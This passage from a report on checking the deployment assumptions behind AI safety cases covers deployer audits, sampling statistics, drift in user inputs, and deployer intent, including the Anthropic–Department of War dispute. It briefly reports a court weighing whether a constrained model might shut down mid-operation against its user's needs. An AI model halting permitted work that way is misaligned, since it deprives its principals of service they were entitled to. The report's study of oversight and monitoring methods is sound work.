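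Refusals can also bias the sample. In Gujarat, about 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the most polluting plants may have been the least likely to file. If a provider selects 60 deployers, ten refuse and the other 50 pass, the result is up to ten breaches in a sample of 60, rather than none in a sample of 50.

### What contracts let a provider inspect

AI providers' contracts already give them several ways to supervise customers. Anthropic requires data retention for some models, OpenAI requires its Daybreak customers to report suspected unauthorised use, and both can cut off accounts. These powers work through the provider's own service or depend on customers to report themselves. EU law mostly requires providers to give information to the companies that build on their models, rather than the reverse.

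The provider would normally need an audit clause in its contract with the health company to inspect the company's servers or interview its staff. Large customers often negotiate their terms in private, so outsiders can't easily tell how common these clauses are or whether anyone uses them. A safety case that relies on audits should quote the clause and give the date of the last audit under it.

A useful clause would specify which systems and records the auditor may see, how far back the records go and how much notice the deployer gets. It would also need to set out what happens after a bad result, since that was missing at Rana Plaza. The health company buys access through a cloud marketplace and may have no detailed contract with the provider. If so, the cloud company would have to include the clause in its own terms or require customers to sign a separate agreement.

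Letting the provider choose and pay the auditor would remove the conflict found in Gujarat but create another, because the provider earns money from the health company and wants a clean result for its safety case. Loblaw, a buyer that benefited from cheap production, was in a similar position and chose the narrower audit. A closer copy of the Gujarat reform would collect a fee from every deployer, have an independent body assign the auditors, and pay a second team to repeat some of their work. In Gujarat, though, a regulator with power over both plants and auditors ran the system. A provider that imposed such audits alone might lose customers to its competitors.

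### Auditing the health assistant

An auditor with full access to the health company could examine several conditions that the provider and the cloud company can't see.

| Condition | On a one-day visit | From six months of records | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions go to the tested model | The code that sends requests | Bills from other AI suppliers, network logs | A system the company didn't disclose |
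| Users see the model's answers unaltered | Test questions in the live app | Stored copies of what users saw, compared with the model's output | Changes to screens that nobody stored |
| Users are adults | The sign-up procedure | Passes, failures and complaints about children's accounts | Borrowed accounts |
| Nobody uses answers to refuse insurance | Data-sharing contracts and staff permissions | Records of exported data, payments from insurers | A conversation copied by hand |

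Bills are good evidence of which models a company used. If the company had secretly sent a tenth of its questions to a cheaper model, that model's provider would have charged for it, and accounts departments tend to keep invoices longer than engineers keep logs. A model running on the company's own machines would produce no invoice of this kind, but it would still use computing power.

The 3/n rule also works within a single deployment. The auditor could choose 60 random hours from the six months and check whether the approved prompt and filters were in force throughout each one. If all 60 hours pass, the assistant was probably out of compliance for at most about 5% of the time. That could still mean roughly nine days of violations, perhaps all in a row after a bad software release. A complete log of changes would be better evidence than a larger sample, because it would show when each violation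 began and ended.

Reading conversations would be the most sensitive part of the audit, because users told the assistant about their illnesses without expecting an auditor to read about them. The company could remove names first, though people often identify themselves in what they write. The auditor can check many of the conditions using only prompts, filter settings and invoices, which contain no medical details.

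The auditor also needs the right skills to check each condition. An accountant can trace an invoice but may not notice a second system prompt hidden in the code, much as the auditors at Rana Plaza couldn't judge a concrete column. The auditor should state in the report which conditions it doesn't cover and make no reassuring remarks about them.

### Deployers too small or too many to audit

A provider with 100,000 deployers could audit 60 at random each year and learn a fair amount about the average deployer, but the audits would deter almost nobody from cheating. Each deployer would have a 0.06% chance of being audited, so the penalty would have to be more than 1,600 times the gain from cheating to deter a purely self-interested company. In Gujarat, by comparison, auditors knew that engineers would repeat one reading in five.

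Audits can cover more traffic by concentrating on large deployers. The card industry draws a similar line at a million transactions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 200 largest of 100,000 deployers send 80% of all deployer traffic. Auditing 60 of those 200 each year would give each a 30% chance of selection. The audits would provide no evidence about the other 99,800 deployers, though, so a cautious safety case would have to allow for breaches anywhere in their 20% of the traffic.

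For the smallest deployers, an audit makes little economic sense. Even the basic factory audit at Rana Plaza cost $1,200, and a review of six months of software records would presumably cost far more. A developer who spends $50 a month on a model would switch to another provider. The provider could instead offer such customers a restricted version of the service, with a fixed system prompt and filters that they can't turn off. Nobody would check whether these customers meet the conditions on users and purposes, so the provider would have to test the model assuming that some don't.

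## Estimating what inputs the model receives

An auditor inside the health company could also read a sample of users' questions and compare them with the ones the provider used in its tests. "Questions resemble the test set" is an input-distribution assumption, meaning a statement about what kinds of requests the model will receive and how often. It is hard to check partly because it combines three statements:

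- Last month's users asked certain kinds of questions, in certain proportions.
- Those questions resembled the test set.
- Future questions will resemble it too.

Anyone with a representative sample of last month's questions can describe them and compare them with the test set. Any statement about future questions is a forecast that can't be confirmed from logs, because those questions don't exist yet.

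Even an estimate of last month's inputs is subject to sampling error. Suppose the safety case allows at most 5% of questions to concern topics missing from the test set, and a reviewer reads a random 1,000. If the true share were exactly 5%, about 95% of such samples would show a share between 3.6% and 6.4%. To be 95% confident that the true share is below the limit, the reviewer would need to find no more than 38 such questions, rather than 50.

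The sample also has to cover different days of the week and times of year, because usage varies with both. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*, tax requests to Claude were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people also asked more medical questions.

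### How Clio groups conversations

A person would need years to read a million conversations, and users would lose their privacy. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic avoids both problems by having Claude do the reading:

1. A model summarises each conversation by answering a set question, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings are close together, and then divides them into groups.
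3. A model gives each group a title and a short description.
4. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Clio shows analysts only the descriptions and counts. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, it put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

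Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviours. One reason is that it deletes small groups to protect individuals. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and can trace results back to accounts, but only a few staff may see these results.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, and nobody could read the underlying conversations to find the errors.

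A badly worded question can also produce false findings. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find something wrong with every one. A reviewer who used such a tool on the health assistant's traffic should therefore allow the answer "nothing notable".

Researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) obtained invented medical details from a local copy of Clio, and argue that such tools need formal privacy guarantees. OpenAI provides such a guarantee for its own usage statistics by adding random noise to the counts, according to its guide to the data. It also merges rare work activities into "Other", so its figures are least informative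 about unusual requests.

### What the published samples leave out

Several companies have published large studies of how people use their models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1.5 million conversations according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, but about 1.1 million according to the HBS AI Institute. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* lists the groups the study excluded. OpenAI now regularly updates similar figures in *Signals individual data* (2026) and describes its sampling method in *Download data and methodology*. Anthropic publishes a similar series, which includes the *Economic Index March 2026 report*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) gives that report's sample size.

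| Study | Sample | Traffic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude.ai conversations | Business plans and the API |
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.1 or 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations | Business and education accounts, under-18s, logged-out users |
| OpenAI's Signals | 100,000 ChatGPT messages a month | Business accounts, the coding agent Codex, under-18s, users who opted out of training, deleted chats, banned accounts |
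| Anthropic's March 2026 report | 1 million conversations from Claude.ai and the direct API | Cloud marketplaces |
| Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers | Three samples of about 250,000 | Team, Enterprise and API customers |

None of these samples would include the health assistant, which is a business product in a cloud marketplace. Leaving out banned accounts also removes some of the people most likely to have sent harmful requests. A provider could use the studies to roughly estimate what consumers ask, but evidence about the assistant has to come from the health company or the cloud company, if either keeps its users' questions.

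### Comparing live questions with test questions

There is some evidence that ordinary safety tests look very different from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether conversations came from a test or from real users. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the material in each group of standard tests as a test, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT traffic. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A provider could run the same check on its medical questions.

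A two-sample test is a more formal comparison. It measures the difference between two samples and calculates how often chance alone would produce one that large. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses a test that counts nearest neighbours. It applies the test to machine-written and made-up text, but the same count could compare questions.

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 test questions and 1,000 live ones. For each test question, software finds the most similar of the other 1,999, and the reviewer counts how often this is another test question. If both sets came from the same source, the expected count would be

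1,000 × 999 / 1,999 ≈ 500

A much higher count means that the test questions resemble each other more than they resemble what users ask.

This can detect a broad difference but easily misses a narrow one. Suppose 20 of the live questions concern something the test set never covers, and the other 980 are just like the test questions. The expected count rises only to 1,000 × 999 / 1,979, or about 505. Chance alone typically moves the count by 15 or more, so the reviewer would see nothing unusual.

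Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, did this with seven public collections of chats, using only the users' messages. For three pairs of collections, they selected conversations so that both sides had the same mix of topics, tasks, follow-up patterns and lengths. The classifiers still identified the right collection 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A provider could therefore match its test set to the live topics exactly and still have questions that differ noticeably from the ones users ask.

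For the health assistant, a classifier could almost certainly tell the test questions from the live ones, since professional test writers and worried patients write differently. That alone wouldn't make the safety figure wrong, because the difference might be mostly spelling. The provider needs to know whether the assistant gives more dangerous answers to the live questions.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided WildChat by date, user group and location. They measured the differences between the parts using samples of 1,000 prompts, then trained models on one part to answer prompts from another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on data that matched the prompts. However, the models were small, and the comparisons judged which answer was better, not whether either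 was dangerous. The result is a good reason to test on live prompts, but it can't be used to correct a safety case for distribution shift.

### How a rare class changes the total

Most kinds of request are rare. Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks in Claude.ai traffic from November 2025, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. The others averaged about 0.025% each. Whether a safety claim is true can still depend on one of these rare kinds of request.

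Suppose, with invented numbers, that the health assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100,000 ordinary questions, but to 1 in 100 questions about taking two prescription medicines together. If those questions make up a share s of the traffic, the overall rate is

(1 − s) × 1/100,000 + s × 1/100

At a share of 0.1%, this comes to 2 in 100,000. At 2%, it is 21 in 100,000, more than twice the promised 1 in 10,000, although the model hasn't changed and 98% of the questions are still ordinary. The rate exceeds the promised limit once the share passes about 0.9%.

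The next table gives the number of randomly chosen questions a reviewer would need to notice a rise from 0.1%. It assumes that the reviewer recognises the class perfectly, catches the change at least 93% of the time, and raises a false alarm less than 0.5% of the time.

| New share of the rare class | Dangerous answers per 100,000 | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3 | About 25,000 |
| 0.9% | 10 | 1,000 |
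| 2% | 21 | 300 |

The changes that matter most are also the easiest to detect. For the rise to 2%, the reviewer would raise the alarm if three or more of 300 questions were of this kind. Detecting the increase in dangerous answers instead would take about 45,000 correctly graded answers.

But some questions will be misclassified. If a classifier wrongly put just 1% of ordinary questions in the medicine-combination class, a sample of 300 would contain about three false matches, and the alarm would go off 64% of the time even if nothing had changed. A person would have to check each match, or the reviewer would need a larger sample and a higher threshold.

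Someone also has to think of the class first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied conversations in which an AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, shows how much work this can take. To define the class, the researchers had a model summarise conversations from Claude's user-feedback data and gathered ideas from people. They then screened 1,499,397 interactions from one week in December 2025 and analysed 7.35% of them more closely.

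If nobody had thought of medicine combinations, the provider would not be counting questions about them. Its test set would probably contain few or none, so it would believe that the 1 in 100,000 rate applied everywhere. Automatic grouping might reveal this class of question, but only in a large sample. If the class makes up 2% of inputs, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 such questions, and a tool that drops groups smaller than 50 would remove them. The nearest-neighbour test would miss them too.

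### Predicting future traffic from past traffic

The best evidence on forecasting comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. To predict a new model's behaviour, they cut conversations with an older model just after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of bad replies with the rate after release.

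When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation differed from the live service. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This suggests that users' requests changed fairly little between releases, or at least in ways that barely affected these failures. Requests to the health assistant may be less stable. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so no one group's habits affect the total much, but a single hospital that began recommending the health assistant to its heart patients could change the assistant's mix of questions within a week. The OpenAI study also excluded API and Enterprise traffic.

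Even the same people change what they ask over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Anthropic reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of traffic in November to 19% in February, although almost all the tasks in the later sample had appeared before. The list of input classes may therefore stay accurate for longer than the estimates of each class's share of traffic.

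Very rare failures are harder to forecast. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Researchers try to extrapolate from smaller samples, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes the assumption that past queries will represent future ones as a hope. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports accurate predictions for unseen queries. Its test covered the extrapolation but not the effect of drift, because it divided 7,725 queries at random into "evaluation" and "deployment" sets, which had the same mix apart from chance.

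A provider that can't see the deployer's questions has to use a substitute. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts with that error are still useful for roughly ranking risks. But if the true rate of dangerous answers were 2.44 times the forecast, a deployment with a forecast of 0.8 per 10,000 would have a true rate of about 1.95, above its promised limit of 1.

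### What monitoring can and can't establish

This assumption is partly checkable, like an assumption about users' ages. The health company can check it for past traffic if somebody keeps the questions or counts them as they arrive. A daily sample of 300 questions would probably reveal a rise to 2% within a day or so.

By then, people have already received the dangerous answers. At 10,000 questions a day, a rate of 21 in 100,000 means about two dangerous answers daily. If the company sampled only once a month and the rise began halfway between samples, about 30 people would receive dangerous answers before the next sample. Monitoring limits how long a false assumption goes unnoticed, but the provider needs the assumption when it decides whether to launch, before there is any traffic to monitor. A small trial would provide some traffic, though its volunteers might not ask the same questions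 as later users.

The provider could therefore replace "questions resemble the test set" with two entries, one for the mix of questions in a dated random sample and one for the rate of dangerous answers to those same questions. The forecast would become a limit with a planned response, such as "The claim holds while questions about combining medicines stay below 0.9% of traffic. The health company will check 1,000 random questions a week and restrict the assistant if five or more are about combining medicines."

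The provider could also reduce the effect of the mix by improving the assistant on the classes of question where it is weakest. If the rate of dangerous answers were at most 1 in 10,000 in every class, the promise would hold for any mix of those classes. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test answers per class, none of them dangerous. That is practical for a few classes but not for thousands.

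Some classes of question would still be unnamed. The health company could count the questions that fit no existing class and have someone read them, which is probably its best chance of discovering a new class early. But it couldn't safely ignore these questions even if there were few of them. If the assistant gave a dangerous answer to every question in some unknown class, and to 1 in 100,000 of all the others, the promise would be broken if that class made up 0.009% of questions, or about one a day.

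## What can be learned about a deployer's intentions

A deployer-intent assumption is a statement about what the deployer means to do with the model, such as "the health company does not use answers to refuse insurance". Even someone with a complete log of the deployer's questions may not be able to tell what it wants the answers for. The settings, users and questions are already fixed when the model answers, but an intention concerns what the deployer will do afterwards, and the deployer may change its mind.

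In security testing, for example, an identity check can't show whether the work is authorised. A consultant could use the same words to ask a model to look for weaknesses in a client's website and in the website of a company that never agreed to a test. Only the client has given the consultant a letter of permission, which the provider normally never sees.

Suppose the provider does see the letter, and it is genuine. The consultant finds a weakness, reports it and gets paid. Six months later the consultant and the client fall out, and the consultant uses the old report to break in, although nothing in the original request was false. Misuse can also happen without any dishonesty. If an insurer bought the health company, it could start using stored conversations that the company had sincerely promised never to misuse.

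### What each kind of evidence shows

The most direct evidence of a deployer's intentions is a customer declaration, a signed statement by the deployer about its users, purpose or practices. OpenAI asks for one from applicants to Daybreak, its trusted access programme for security work. Applicants must also agree to clarify their answers before and after they get access. According to the application form, the consequence of inaccurate information is a delayed or failed application.

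A declaration is weak evidence because dishonest applicants can sign it too. Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants intends harm, every honest applicant signs, and the form deters one in ten of those who intend harm. About 1 in 1,100 signers would still intend harm. The declaration becomes more useful after something goes wrong, because the provider can close an account over a false statement without proving what the customer was planning. It is also more useful if somebody checks it, as with the end-use statements that exporters collect.

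A stated professional use is easier to check against outside facts. The provider can find out whether a security firm exists and whether a named client confirms the contract. Confirmation shows that the applicant has a good reason to ask such questions, but not that every question serves that reason. A real tester could also run an unauthorised test, which the provider would struggle to distinguish from authorised work.

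Conduct over time is harder to fake, since a dishonest customer has to keep up the pretence for months. An honest consultant's requests should mostly concern clients' systems and fall within the dates of the contracts. Requests about forty unrelated organisations in one week, with no report for any of them, would need explaining. Software can detect such a pattern, but Anthropic still sees value in having a person review each flag to confirm real misuse and clear false positives, for instance by telephoning the client. Neither method would reveal the insurance problem from the requests, because it doesn't change them.

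Providers can also point to past enforcement. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude. If this is true, Anthropic's threat to close accounts is credible even when closing them is expensive. The statement doesn't show how much abuse went unnoticed, and a ban based on a firm's political links doesn't depend on what the firm intended to do.

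### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest ones. A provider with a million accounts would then have 10 malicious ones, of which the detector flags 9. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,990 honest ones. The share of flags that are correct is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.009

or just under 1%. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 1,000 honest customers to remove nine malicious ones.

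The flag still carries information, because it raises the chance that an account is malicious from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. That is a good reason to look more closely and a poor reason to accuse anyone. The result depends heavily on how common malicious accounts are:

| Malicious accounts | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
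| 1 in 100 | 90% |

A second check by human reviewers helps. If they confirm 90% of the flagged malicious accounts and clear 99% of the flagged honest ones, about 8 malicious and 10 honest accounts remain, so 45% of the confirmed accounts are malicious. But this assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Honest security testers get flagged because their work looks like an attack, and it may look like one to a reviewer too. Calling the client is better than rereading the same log because it adds new evidence.

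The base rate of malicious accounts is the hardest of these numbers to find, because counting them requires knowing people's intentions. A provider knows how many it has caught, but it can't easily tell whether a low count means few attackers or a poor detector.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department

A military deployer's intentions are even harder to learn, because it may keep its requests secret from the provider. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

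The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that these prohibitions were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or the risk score that a monitoring tool gave each one, and the tool couldn't block anything. Anthropic therefore had to take the department's word that it was following the two prohibitions.

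In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In his statement of 26 February 2026, Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind on surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

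The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. But he also said the department wouldn't let any company dictate terms to it. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

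Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave a more specific reason for that fear. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to a prohibition. If so, the department's objection was reasonable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

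Anthropic and the department disagreed less about what the department planned to do than about what it should have to promise. Anthropic wanted a promise about two named uses, while the department offered to obey the law, which can change and which officials may interpret in secret legal opinions. Anthropic's wording was also vague, because somebody would have had to decide how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass".

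### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI made its own agreement with the department the day after Amodei's statement. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use its models in classified work "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits on surveillance and weapons. OpenAI also kept some control over how the models run. Its terms differ greatly in what anyone could inspect:

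| Term | What would show a breach | Could anyone inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field | A copy running elsewhere | Yes, if OpenAI controls every copy |
| OpenAI runs its own safety filters | Requests that bypass them | Yes, OpenAI |
| OpenAI staff with security clearance stay involved | Their names and access rights | Yes, though the published terms don't list what they may see |
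| Defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA don't use the service | An account at such an agency | In part, because another office could pass answers on |
| No intentional domestic surveillance | An official's purpose | No |
| Use only for lawful purposes | A legal judgement about each use | No |

OpenAI argues that because it runs the service itself, it can independently verify that the department respects the limits. This is plausible for some breaches. A filter could detect a request to sort through thousands of Americans' location records, but it couldn't establish whether the analyst had a warrant or whether the Americans were in the data by accident.

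OpenAI added the ban on intentional surveillance on 2 March, after what The Intercept (2026) described as widespread criticism of the vague original terms. The new text explicitly covers personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had described. But it prohibits only "deliberate" tracking, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asked how that applies to Americans whose details appear incidentally in large datasets. The digital rights group EFF called such language "weasel words" and argued that technical assurances have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

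OpenAI argues that several protections work together. The contract refers to surveillance and weapons law as it stood at signing, so a later change in the law wouldn't loosen the limits, and OpenAI can end the agreement if the department breaks it. OpenAI also reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement excludes. Where a model runs is much easier to inspect than the deployer's purpose, but this restriction prevents such weapons only if they can't take instructions from a model over a network.

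OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The agreement did give OpenAI more ways to notice a breach. Anthropic's prohibitions were stricter on paper, because they covered mass surveillance even if it was legal or unintentional, but Anthropic had no means of enforcing them. An article in Lawfare argues that enforcement of such agreements depends less on their terms than on the technical controls a supplier keeps after deployment, and that this is an inadequate way to govern surveillance or autonomous weapons.

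### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby military base.

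US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that runs Claude alongside other AI tools. Senior US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

In an interview reported in *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026), Amodei said he didn't know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike, because Anthropic had no access to that information. He also said the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought the principle of a human making the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web found these statements difficult to reconcile in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Amodei may have been relying on what he knew of the military's usual procedures. But Anthropic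 had no record that could have proved him wrong, so a safety case couldn't use his belief as evidence.

Even if a person approved the strike, their approval is weak evidence that they checked it carefully. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so each review could have taken much longer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of military AI, still warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the project behind Maven, worried that officers would use the time they saved to make more decisions instead of better ones. Amodei told Manson and Chang that a more effective US military deters wars, and that policy has to stay with military decision-makers.

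By late October the Pentagon still hadn't published its inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but this doesn't show whether Claude was involved. A United Nations mission had said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The strike's legality was still in dispute nearly eight months later. A term that permits only lawful purposes gives a provider little help in deciding whether to answer the next request. If the planners meant to hit only the base, an assumption about their purpose could have been true and the children would still have died.

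### How two courts treated motive

The dispute over Claude also led the department to judge the intentions of its supplier, Anthropic. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

One of the laws concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down that designation. Lin found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

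The other law, from 2018, has a broader definition. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law, two to one. The majority held that the designation required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the majority accepted that this could deny the department functions it needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges took seriously the possibility that a constrained model could shut down during an operation. They found no retaliation and had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

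Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. As the disagreement shows, a test based on conduct spares a court from establishing a motive, but it may treat a supplier who states its limits in advance like a saboteur who hides them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

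### Replacing the intention with conduct

Someone writing a safety case can make the same exchange deliberately. They ask what the deployer would have to do to carry out the unwanted purpose, look for a step that leaves a record, and state the assumption in terms of that step or its effect.

The assumption "a human makes the final decision", for example, could be restated as "the system releases no target until a named officer has opened the evidence and signed". The system would log the time of each step, so a reviewer with the right clearance could see how long officers took and how often they rejected a suggestion. If officers approved 500 suggestions in a row, each within seconds, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt that anyone was really deciding.

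To refuse somebody insurance because of what they told the health assistant, the health company would have to get the conversation, or something derived from it, to whoever decides on applications. There are several places to block or detect this:

| Replacement for "does not use answers to refuse insurance" | Record | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody who decides on insurance can open the assistant's conversations | Access permissions and logs | Conversations that a colleague copies by hand |
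| The company sends no data from the assistant to insurers | Export logs, contracts and payments | Use by an insurance team inside the company; it also stops users who want their records sent to support a claim |
| The company deletes every conversation after 30 days | Deletion logs and searches of storage | Use within the 30 days, and any copies made by then |
| Using the assistant does not make a refusal more likely | Refusal rates | Small effects, and refusals aimed at a few people |

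The last version is about an effect, so it covers every way a conversation could reach an insurer, including being copied by hand. It is also the easiest to test badly, because people who consult a health assistant are probably less healthy than average, and an insurer might refuse them more often without having seen their conversations.

A fairer test would use invented applicants who submit equivalent forms. Half of them would first ask the assistant about a heart condition, using the name on their form. If insurers normally refused 10% of such applications and leaked conversations raised this to 20%, a test with about 200 applications in each group would detect the difference four times out of five. Since invented applications could count as fraud, a regulator would probably have to run or approve the test.

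As with any narrowed assumption, the original sentence should stay on the list above its replacements, because the rules on access and exports cover only the routes that somebody thought of. The rules also don't distinguish people who are to blame from people who aren't. An engineer who sets a permission wrongly breaks the access rule even if nobody looks at a conversation, while a manager who tries to use the conversations and finds them locked breaks no rule.

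The replacements also differ in how well they protect users if the deployer's intentions change. An insurer that bought the health company could rewrite the permissions and start sharing data within a day, but it couldn't use deleted conversations. Deletion therefore gives some protection even against purposes nobody has thought of yet. But it also means that users lose the history of their test results, and an auditor can't read what the assistant told anyone months earlier.

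## How much weight each kind of assumption can bear in a safety case

Access rules and deletion dates can fail too, so a safety case has to allow for the times when an assumption is false. The risk from a deployment that depends on an assumption A has two parts:

risk = P(harm if A holds) × P(A holds) + P(harm if A fails) × P(A fails)

Suppose A is the assumption that a safety classifier is on. With invented figures, 1 session in 100,000 ends in harm when it is on and 2 in 100 when it is off, and it is off in 5% of sessions. The risk is

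0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00101

or about 101 in 100,000. Sessions with the classifier on contribute less than 1 of those 101. A provider that ran its tests only with the classifier on would report a risk of 1 in 100,000, and improving that result would hardly help. Even a perfect score would leave the total at 100.

Keeping the total at 2 in 100,000 means the classifier can be off in only about 1 in 2,000 sessions. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence requires checking about 6,000 random sessions and finding none where it was off.

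The provider could also make the model safer when the classifier is off. If only 20 in 100,000 sessions without the classifier ended in harm, the overall rate would be about 1.95 in 100,000 even with the classifier off 5% of the time. Showing this would take about 15,000 harmless test sessions with the classifier off, but the provider can run those before launch without anyone else's cooperation. After launch, 60 randomly sampled sessions, all with the classifier on, would be enough to support the 5% figure.

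Providers often don't know how risky a model is when a deployment assumption fails, because they test it under the conditions they assume. A cautious reader then has to count every session where the assumption fails as harmful. If the safety case allows harm in at most 1 session in 100,000, the assumption can fail no more often than that, and showing this would take about 300,000 checks with no failures.

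### What a 5% chance of failure means

The 5% could mean that the classifier is off in one session in 20, or that there is a 5% chance it is off in all of them. The average risk is the same, but in the second case the true rate is either 1 or 2,000 in 100,000, and a single check would show which. A deployer's purpose also applies to the whole deployment, but it can't be learned from any session.

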